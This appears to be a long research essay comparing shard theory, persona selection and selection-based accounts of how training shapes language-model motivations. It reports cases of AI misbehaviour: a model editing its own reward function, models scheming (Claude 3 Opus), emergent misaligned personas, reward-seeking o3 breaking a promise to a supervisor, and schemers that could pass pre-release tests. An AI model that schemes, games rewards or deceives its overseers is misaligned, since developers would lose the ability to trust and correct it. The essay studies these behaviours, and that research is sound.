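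They also built steering vectors. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese in the maze, made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a "top-right vector" made it more likely to go to the top-right corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, as one would expect if the two influences were at least partly separate. But adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't reduce corner-seeking.

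These results don't prove that the network contains a cheese shard. One reader asked why the team treated a cheese-tracking channel as part of a motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. Editing a belief about the cheese's location would also redirect the mouse, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A single preference that weighed cheese against the corner could also explain many of the choices, although it explains the effect of straight-line distance less well.

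The experiment shows that one simple reward can produce an agent whose apparent goals depend on context. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the maze network, like the networks that learned chess and Go without human games, had no simulated people to reuse. We can't infer from it whether reward would build separate shards in a model that had them.

### Networks that already have concepts

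In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that people and language models both get most of their cognition from learning to predict, and that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs it. He also divided human values into two parts, a bias in which plans come to mind and the ability to compare plans and prefer one over another. As an example of the bias, someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building will imagine firefighters rescuing her, and probably won't imagine an explosion throwing her body clear.

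In the toy formula, pretraining would supply most of the base score, making some replies likely before reward has strengthened anything. This reading is a reconstruction, but it lets shard theory include what a network learns from human text. A shard theorist then doesn't have to attribute all of a model's kindness to reward. If the base score already favours kind replies across many contexts, reinforcement may only need to adjust it.

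Turner later said that he had overlooked the importance of pretraining. In 2022, he had argued that an agent early in reinforcement learning wouldn't be thinking about reward, so reward couldn't strengthen such thoughts. But a language model's pretraining data includes text about reward, so it can represent the concept before reinforcement learning starts. By 2025, Turner had accepted that reinforcement could strengthen reward-seeking shards, and he considered reward optimisation more likely than before. He still predicted that it wouldn't arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

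One of his reasons for the change closely resembles persona selection. Pretrained models learn a stereotype that smart AIs are always trying to get reward. If a model then classifies itself as a smart AI, the stereotype may guide its behavior. The shard theorist is here explaining a motivation by the kind of character the model takes itself to be, so reward doesn't have to create the motivation from nothing.

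Turner also proposed a test to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a trained model chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, in varied situations, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Researchers could then train another model on text with no descriptions of AI or reward hacking and see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, the stereotype can't be the whole explanation. Turner distinguishes this behaviour from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as by hardcoding the answers to a programming test. He cites an experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That result comes from one model in one setting, and more reinforcement learning could change the rate.

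### The core and the optimistic additions

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC in the first section) divided shard theory into nine theses and assessed each one. Chan was sympathetic to the programme but had reservations about most of it.

| Thesis | Chan's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modelled as made of shards | It is unclear how to find a shard in a network |
| 2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model | Smart agents probably do have world models |
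| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | The theory doesn't say how bids combine |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent optimises | Training on many tasks may favour agents that pursue reward itself |
| 5. Shards that act strategically will seize power | They might merge with other shards instead |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture | Different architectures can solve the same task differently |
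| 7. Developers can reliably shape final values by varying rewards | This may be very hard in practice |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | Studying it separately is still useful |
| 9. The theory describes human values well | It doesn't match Chan's own experience well |

The first four theses are the core of the theory and the ones that matter for comparing it with persona selection. They describe what an agent is made of and how reward changes it. Someone could accept all four and still doubt that developers can control which shards form.

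The optimism comes mainly from the seventh and eighth. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, like the mouse that runs past the cheese. Shard theorists hope to understand training well enough to produce good values even with an imperfect reward. Chan responds with the example of small networks trained to do modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks do this with waves of particular frequencies, and changing only the random starting point changed the frequencies. If researchers can't predict that, predicting a large model's values from its rewards looks very difficult.

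The fifth thesis allows shards to become fewer or less equal over time. A shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop, so their shard for sweets never activates or gets reinforced. In the toy formula, the shard for sweets would keep its old weight. It would lose influence only relative to shards that kept growing, unless another part of training removed computations the network wasn't using.

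Critics point out that many human values are partly heritable, which seems odd if experience builds them. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although genes presumably don't encode mathematics. Chan notes that the theory could be wrong about people and still be right about artificial networks.

### Is it too vague, and will it last?

The most serious objection is that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one. For any behaviour, a supporter can propose a shard that favours it and a gate that opens at the right moment. With enough shards, the toy formula could fit almost any set of choices.

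Defenders reply that the theory ties each shard to a history of reinforcement, so they can't posit a new shard to explain each behaviour. Turner's advance prediction about straight-line distance in the maze is the best support for this reply, because the usual view of reward gave no reason to expect the effect. But the prediction concerned one network with a simple, fully known reward. For a commercial language model, outsiders don't know the full history of rewards, and pretraining has shaped much of the behaviour. To run a similar test on such a model, researchers would have to say in advance which contexts share a shard, then train the model in one of them and measure its behaviour in the others.

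Other critics find the theory unoriginal because machine-learning researchers often assume that networks are collections of heuristics. Turner answers that "collections of heuristics" suggests a pile of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory describes interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence. The difference in emphasis is real, but it does not explain how a collection of shards becomes an agent that acts consistently.

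Chan and Turner also disagree about how far training will favour the pursuit of reward. Chan argues that if developers select hard enough for agents that do well by some measure, they should expect agents that care about something like that measure. Turner replies that this leaves out how training would produce such agents. Wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no series of small mutations leads to them. Likewise, a network can't learn a high-scoring trick that it never tries. This is a good answer for tricks that are hard to discover, but a weaker one for reward-seeking in language models, which, as Turner now accepts, may have relevant thoughts before reinforcement begins.

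Seth Herd, who has a background in computational neuroscience, doubts that shard theory will keep describing language models well as they get smarter. In the discussion in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, he says that the theory describes current models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans, but he expects smarter models to become more coherent by reflecting on themselves. He thinks they may end up maximising whichever goals win the competition among their shards, and may also form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue it.

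Turner's earlier writing contains a partial reply. A person who has never taken cocaine can foresee that it would change what they care about, and so avoid it. An agent that cares about clearing trash could likewise foresee that chasing reward would leave the trash where it is. Reflection might therefore protect an agent's existing values, but only if they are already strong enough to guide it. It also doesn't stop those values from merging into a single goal.

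Another participant in the same discussion asks whether Herd's point is an objection at all, since the fifth thesis already says that strategic shards will take over. If they do, the theory might describe only an intermediate stage. One commenter on Chan's post answers that a coherent agent would still be made of shards, because its planning and its evaluation of plans would both consist of them. That may be true, but if "made of shards" describes a perfectly unified agent as well as a divided one, it no longer predicts how either will behave. Shard theory makes testable predictions only in the version where different contexts still activate different influences, and training can change some of them without changing others.

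## The case that a persona is a coordinated bundle of shards

Shards that respond to different contexts can still be related. A caring person's patience, tact and habit of checking on friends show in different circumstances, but people who have one of these traits often have the others. A persona could likewise be a group of shards that often occur together in a language model. A discussion participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggests connecting shard theory to personas as a next step. Little published work does so, and the account below is a reconstruction from the two literatures.

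### Gates that depend on a persona

In the toy formula for shards, each gate depends only on the context x. Suppose it also depends on a persona variable z, which represents the character the network is currently writing. The score of an action a becomes

s(a, x, z) = b(a, x) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x, z) · wᵢ · uᵢ(a)

These scores give the probability of each action under one persona, π(a | x, z), in the same way as before. The network's overall behaviour is the average of these probabilities over personas, π(a | x) = Σ q(z | x) · π(a | x, z), where q(z | x) is the probability that the context selects persona z.

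Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, use an equation of the same form to explain why one persona prompt helps a model on some tasks and hurts it on others. They also assume, as the bundle account requires, that once the task and z are fixed, the persona description in the prompt has no further effect on what the model does.

If the context x affects the gates only by selecting a persona z, then gᵢ(x, z) reduces to gᵢ(z), and the persona alone sets the gates. At the other extreme, z has no effect, the gates reduce to gᵢ(x), and there are only separate shards. A believable character needs gates that depend on both. Someone caring would comfort the panicking presenter but has no reason to comfort a user who wants to convert dollars to euros, so the comfort gate must respond to the situation as well as the persona. On the compatibilist view, z shifts many gates together, so the character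 and the situation predict most of what the shards do.

A common cause can make two gates open together more often than they would by chance, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a model's conversations select a caring persona and half a brusque one. The comfort gate and the patience gate each open in 90% of the caring conversations and 10% of the brusque ones, and they vary independently within each persona. Each gate is therefore open in half of all conversations. If the gates were unrelated, both would be open in 25% of conversations, but here both are open in 41%. Seeing the model offer comfort therefore raises the probability of patience from 50% to 82%. If we already know that the persona is caring, the probability of patience is 90% whether or not the model offers comfort.

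Correlations like this are easy to misread, since two gates might open together just because both respond to signs of distress. The network also computes z from the context x, so some complicated function of x could explain anything that z explains. The bundle claim therefore requires that, inside the network, the context changes a representation of the character and that representation changes the gates.

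### Three tests for a bundle

Three tests would separate a real bundle from a convenient label:

1. The gates share a cause. When researchers keep the request the same and vary only the evidence about who is speaking, the shards should become more or less active together, and a representation of the character should account for this.
2. Knowing the persona makes the shard details nearly redundant. A short description of the character, together with the situation, should predict behaviour almost as well as a full list of active shards and their strengths.
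3. Intervening on the persona moves many traits together. Changing z while leaving x alone should alter comfort, patience and honesty at once, in the directions that the character suggests. A random change of the same size should not, and suppressing one shard should mostly affect that shard's own behaviour.

The description in the redundancy test has to be short. A long one could list an exception for every context where the shards behave unexpectedly, and any network would then count as having a persona. The intervention test can give a false positive, because a single shard whose gate is open almost everywhere would also produce broad effects without coordinating anything. To show that a persona is a bundle, researchers need to find influences that can operate separately and then show that one variable controls them.

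### Reinforcement as selection

For one common training objective, updating on evidence about a character and strengthening computations turn out to be two descriptions of the same operation. The objective is the reward with a KL penalty, E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the old policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

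π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof. For each prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Taking logarithms gives a reading they do not discuss, which is closer to shard theory. Since log π* = log π₀ + r/β − log Z, the optimal policy adds r/β to each reply's score. In the toy formula, scores rise this way when the shards that favour a rewarded reply gain weight.

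Now suppose the old policy is a mixture of personas, so that π₀(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · π₀(y | x, z). The following split is a derivation from the result of Korbak and colleagues, not something they state. Let Z_z(x) be the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that persona z would give. The optimal policy is then also a mixture, with

p*(z | x) = p(z | x) · Z_z(x) / Z(x)

π*(y | x, z) = π₀(y | x, z) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_z(x)

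Multiplying the two lines cancels Z_z(x), and summing over the personas gives back the original formula, so the split is exact. The equation for p* reweights the personas, giving a larger share to those whose usual replies earn more reward. The other equation changes how each persona replies.

For example, a model might play a careful character with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.1. Developers reward a particular answer enough that its factor, exp(r/β), is 4. All other answers get no reward, so their factor is 1.

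| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of the rewarded answer before | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average factor, Z_z | 1.15 | 2.80 |
| Share after training | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Chance of the rewarded answer after | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The careful character's average factor is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. Weighting the two characters' averages by their shares gives Z = 1.315, and the careless character's share becomes 0.1 × 2.8 / 1.315, or about 0.21. The chance of the rewarded answer rises from about 11% to 32%. Changing the shares alone would have raised it to only 17%, and changing the characters from within, to 24%. So even when a model is a mixture of personas, reward can affect its behavior less by selecting among them than by changing the personas themselves.

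With a much stronger reward, the careless character's share approaches 57%. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that the careless character is answering after one observation of the rewarded answer. With a reward that strong, however, the careful character also gives that answer nearly every time. More training on the same prompt doesn't raise the share further because the penalty fixes the optimum, so the share doesn't reach the near-certainty that repeated updating produced in the insecure-code example.

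Real training only approximates this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues say their view doesn't yet explain why reward in real training runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

More seriously for comparing the two accounts, the formula applies to each trained prompt separately and does not determine how a network responds to new prompts. Suppose on some new prompt the careful character would give a harmful reply 1% of the time and the careless one 50%. Three networks could all give the rewarded answer 32% of the time on the trained prompt and still differ on the new one.

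| What training changed | Careless share on the new prompt | Harmful replies on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A shard active only on the trained prompt | 10% | 6% |
| Both parts of the split, with the new shares carrying over | 21% | 11% |
| Only the shares, which carry over | 49% | 25% |

These networks score the same on the training objective. The result depends on how the network is built, specifically whether it uses one persona variable for both prompts.

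*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds a similar gap in real models. The paper compares how often models fine-tuned towards an unsafe persona showed it on familiar prompts and on new ones. After a standard transformation, the two rates often had a linear relationship, so one predicted the other. A shared persona variable would produce this relationship. But when the researchers restricted training to three consecutive layers or blocks, the slope depended on where those layers were, and the rate on new prompts rose more steeply with the rate on familiar ones if they were early in the network. Perhaps early layers help determine the persona, while later ones can change replies without changing the persona, but that is a guess.

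### Is a trait direction a persona?

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find directions for character traits. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short description, the procedure writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, then finds the direction by subtraction, as in the warmth example. The researchers applied it to two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

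Steering with these vectors produced the matching traits. When system prompts encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees, the vector's activity before the response predicted how strongly the trait appeared. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts and training shift behaviour through the same vectors, which is what we would expect if both supply evidence about a character.

The best sign of a common cause is that models trained on maths problems with mistaken answers became more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to make things up, although wrong answers in maths don't directly teach any of these traits. A change in persona would explain this, but training might instead have shifted the models along three separate directions at once. The steering experiments don't rule that out, because they show only that each vector produces its own trait. To pass the intervention test,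 researchers would need to find something that controls all three traits.

Each vector may be a small bundle. Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which also respond to examples in pretraining text. These features could be shards, with "evil" as the name for their sum. To count as shards, each would have to influence decisions when active, which the breakdown alone doesn't show.

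Other work measures how separate the traits are. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average of about 0.09 between trait directions in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds several nearly perpendicular axes for the Big Five personality traits, whereas earlier work had proposed a single personality direction.

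These results count against a persona being a single direction in the network, but they are compatible with it being a bundle. The Big Five personality traits vary fairly independently across people, yet every person has a particular level of each. Similarly, z could set values along many perpendicular directions at once. A persona would then be the full combination of these values, with each trait direction being one dimension along which characters differ.

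The directions used to steer a model's personality traits are not fully independent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that some traits overlap, such as agreeableness and openness, and that forcing all the trait directions to be exactly perpendicular made steering much less effective. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfere when researchers steer with both, and concludes that persona vectors are better for mapping a model's traits than for adjusting each one separately. These findings mildly support the view that traits are coordinated. The shared component could be a character, but it could also be something every coherent reply needs, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* suggests.

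### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature that represents a character instead of one trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the original and fine-tuned models' activations on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

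The most effective of the ten responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues call this a "toxic persona" feature because it is tied to characters more than to any one kind of harm. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Some tell the model to become a character without rules, while others disguise the request, for instance as historical research. A random character jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time.

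Wang and colleagues also added the feature to the original model, without any further training, and measured how well the model then predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on nearly every set of correct advice. So an optimiser could reduce the loss on bad advice just by making an existing character more active, as the persona account says it does. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers at that level. A persona can apparently become more active before it visibly changes the model's behaviour.

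Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became more broadly misaligned, and characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its private reasoning. A reward carries little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This matters to the compatibilist because reinforcement, the process that shard theory relies on, seems to strengthen a character from pretraining.

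### One switch or several?

Wang and colleagues' other features complicate the idea that a single toxic persona is the common cause. Several of the ten concern sarcasm, and they produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature; each was more like a blend.

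OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked instead at features that became less active after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. Yet many of the features that could repair a misaligned model caused little misalignment when suppressed in a healthy one. The post concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. It also speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing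 the default one. If that is right, the two groups are parts of one coordinated change, though nobody has yet shown what coordinates them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in four open models, where training activated features for deception and manipulation and suppressed features for the assistant's identity.

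The best evidence for a cause that exists before training comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and sport, and found four small sets of directions that overlapped about 650 times more than random sets would.

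Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none. These results come close to passing both the common-cause and the intervention tests. But they concern only one model, and the removal also eliminated the narrow bad advice that training was supposed to teach. Nadaf didn't test whether the model had simply lost the ability to portray a bad character.

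Removing the directions after training removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf says the behaviour may have other routes by then, or removal may just work less well at that stage. Other routes would fit the compatibilist model, in which a persona helps a behaviour form and reward then strengthens shards that can produce it without the persona. But every such shard also weakens the claim that knowing the persona is enough.

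Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a clearer failure of coordination. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although the security and legal models were among the most harmful. Early analysis of the activations also found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular.

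A defender of the bundle could say that the second group plays a coherent character who does harm and denies it. But they would have to explain in advance why training on bad legal advice selects a character who denies the harm, while training on bad medical advice selects one who admits it. The separation wasn't complete, since on a broader set of questions the denying models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself. That would fit gates that respond to a shared persona to different degrees.

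Harmful training may damage the persona variable as well as reset it. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four families answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers were more extreme and the same character answered less consistently. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also spread over fewer dimensions. If training blurs the representation of who is speaking, some of the resulting misbehaviour may not belong to any particular character.

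### What lies beneath the character

Some alignment researchers accept persona selection as a good first-order account of a model's behaviour across contexts but want a second-order account of the motivations behind that behaviour. They distinguish the model's behaviour, its aims in a given episode, and the lasting structure that produces those aims. The structure includes drives towards certain actions, values that serve as standards, and priorities that settle which drives or values give way when they conflict. Differences in priorities may show only on rare prompts.

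Some researchers propose reconstructing a model's implicit constitution, a ranking of its values and priorities, from its behaviour, its explanations and its internal activity. A successful reconstruction might show that helpfulness ranks below avoiding harm and let researchers predict exactly where one gives way to the other. A bundle of shards is one candidate for the underlying structure, but the researchers don't assume that the parts are shards, and they warn that English words like "drive" and "value" may describe the structure badly. If no short description in words captures it, a model could have a real persona and still fail the redundancy test as people would run it.

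The gated model also leaves out priorities, because it only adds up scores. Suppose only a false reassurance would calm the panicking presenter. Describing the Assistant as "kind and honest" doesn't settle what it will say. If the model simply adds the scores for comfort and honesty, enough distress should make it lie. If honesty has strict priority, perhaps because it closes the comfort gate whenever comfort would require a lie, no amount of distress will make it lie. An experimenter could make the presenter gradually more desperate, keep the false reassurance the same, and see whether the model ever gives it.

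## The case that both describe results of selection during training

A third view treats personas and shards as two kinds of thing that training can strengthen. It comes from the behavioral selection model, which two AI safety researchers set out in December 2025. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning any computation that influences an AI's actions and can gain or lose influence in training. Their first example, taken from Turner, is a circuit that makes a robot grab nearby trash. The persona selection account also calls a persona a type of cognitive pattern, but uses the term more loosely. If both personas and shards fit the definition, one network could contain both, and the useful question is which of them training favours.

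### How a pattern gains influence

A pattern's influence is how much it affects what the model does. One could measure this by removing the pattern, perhaps by deleting a direction from the activations, and seeing how much the model's action probabilities change. In a given context, the influence would be KL(π₋ ‖ π), where π gives the ordinary model's action probabilities and π₋ gives them with the pattern removed. This is only an illustration, because deleting a direction may not remove anything meaningful.

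A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to some result. The result can be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one. This definition can describe any behaviour, as its proponents admit, because one can always posit a motivation to do exactly what the model did. The account makes predictions only because it also includes claims about which motivations training will select.

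It uses a causal graph for that, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the example of a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how a reward model scores the code. Those two things determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence each pattern will have in deployment, when people use the model. Influence in deployment has further effects, such as more power for the agent. To predict how strongly training selects a motivation, one works out which actions the motivation would produce and follows the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment.

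Training can strengthen a motivation whose goal isn't reward. Suppose an agent is motivated to get a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If its best option is to pass the tests it is rewarded for passing, doing so raises both the logged number and the reward that the training algorithm uses, so training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the file instead, the reward used in training doesn't change, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation.

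The model combines selection pressure with an implicit prior, which covers everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others. Much of this prior comes from pretraining. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Training may also favour patterns that need fewer parameters or less computation.

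Shard theory is mainly about selection pressure because it emphasizes reward, while persona selection is mainly about the prior because its characters come from pretraining. This mapping is a reconstruction, although the researchers do compare their two factors, selection pressure and the prior, to Bayesian updating. It fits shard theory imperfectly because shard theorists expect an agent's values to depend on the path training took, which the behavioral selection model handles badly. For example, an agent that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward, but the causal graph would still show cheating as a good way to gain influence.

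### Three kinds of motivation that earn the same reward

Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes the tests, and some of the tests are wrong. An honest engineer would sometimes lose reward by writing correct code. The researchers describe three kinds of motivation that would avoid this loss.

| Motivation | What the model wants | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, influence in deployment, or something close to them in the causal graph | Keeps pursuing whatever training would favour |
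| Scheming | Something it can get only by having influence later, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power when it has a good opportunity |
| A kludge | Many narrower things, such as passing tests or pleasing reviewers, which together earn the most reward | Depends on which motives it has and when they are active |

A kludge comes closest to a collection of shards, because some of its motives may matter only in certain contexts. Scheming can also depend on context. The researchers cite Claude 3 Opus, which schemed for animal welfare in some situations and for harmlessness in others, though it may have cared about both throughout.

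All three would pass the same tests in training, so developers need another way to tell them apart. One proposal is an "honest test", where developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, while a schemer should refuse if accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. Careful testing before release can therefore select against simple reward-seekers and leave competent schemers in place.

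Varied training should work against kludges. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge of narrow motives may include none that fits. If the model still knows what would earn reward there, reinforcement will strengthen whichever general motive made it act on that knowledge. But developers may vary the tasks without varying the rewards much. If they rely on a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each might be enough.

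A character can be general in the same way. "Do what a conscientious engineer would do" applies in almost any programming environment, and it usually earns reward when the tests are good. This extension to personas is a reconstruction. If it is right, variety counts against a large set of unconnected shards. Whether variety also favours reward-seeking over a helpful Assistant depends on how often being helpful lowers the model's reward.

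In a 2026 follow-up, one of the researchers stressed that two models can cheat equally often for different reasons. A model with a general desire for reward might find new and dangerous ways to get it, whereas one running on a kludge tuned to its training tasks probably wouldn't. The researcher also named reflection as a large omission, since a model that reflects on its motives may change them, and this might matter more than selection. Culture shapes much of human motivation, and something similar could happen to AIs that share memories after training. In that case, the shards or personas produced by training would not by themselves determine how the models later behave.

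### How traits spread

Some recent work puts selection into equations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each reply to a prompt by a factor w, whose average is 1. If s is how much of some trait a reply has, then

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

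where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to have larger factors. The full equation has a second term for changes in s within each reply, but the text of a reply is fixed, so that term is zero here. For the KL-penalised objective, w is exp(r/β)/Z, and the equation is exact at the optimum.

For example, a model might give accurate and inaccurate replies equally often, with 60% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones being warm. Developers reward only accuracy, strongly enough that exp(r/β) is 4 for an accurate reply and 1 for an inaccurate one. The average is 2.5, so w is 1.6 for accurate replies and 0.4 for inaccurate ones. Accurate replies rise from 50% to 80%, and warm replies rise from 50% to 56%, although developers did not reward warmth. The covariance between w and warmth is 0.06, which equals the increase in the proportion of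 warm replies.

*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests this on a policy that is a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. A hidden measure of quality determines the reward, while the trait is correlated with quality but does not affect the reward. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common during training, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. This result fits both persona selection and shard theory. Warmth might spread because a caring character takes more trouble over accuracy, or because two separate shards happened to be active together, and the covariance is the same in both cases.

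Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of training, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why this could happen, take an invented example in which training consists of 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 could reinforce both a local habit and a general strategy such as seeking reward. If the updates are spread evenly over 50 environments, each local habit gets 20. A general strategy that carries over to other environments at half strength gets the equivalent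 of 20 + 0.5 × 980, or 510, in each one.

The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If the reward-seeking attempts have probability p and earn q₁ on average, and the others earn q₀, the expected reward is p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀. If z is the log-odds of p, the slope of expected reward with respect to z is p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀). So reward-seeking grows only if it earns more, and it grows slowly while it is rare. When q₁ − q₀ is 0.2, the slope is about 0.0002 at p = 0.1% and 0.05 at p = 50%.

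This gives the prior a lasting effect. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour, in which a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome. In *Physics of RL*, the ordinary skill also improves with practice, and nearly all early attempts use it, so it may catch up with reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking takes over if its advantage lasts long enough or if it improves faster. Adding environments can compensate for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, provided that it helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the ordinary skill.

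Those are large assumptions. One commenter objected that reward-seeking itself takes resources, so if it works only when the model already has the local skill, improving that skill directly may be more efficient. The commenter also noted that arithmetic helps in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The theoretical model also treats the two skills as unconnected, which its author considers unrealistic. The prediction about variety therefore needs evidence from real training runs.

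### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They wrote documents, in the style of pretraining text, implying that the grader preferred one thing and the developers or users another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They considered a model more reward-seeking the more its two copies differed in the direction of the grader's stated preferences.

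The prompt omitted the grader's preference because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test, as some models do. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

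| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

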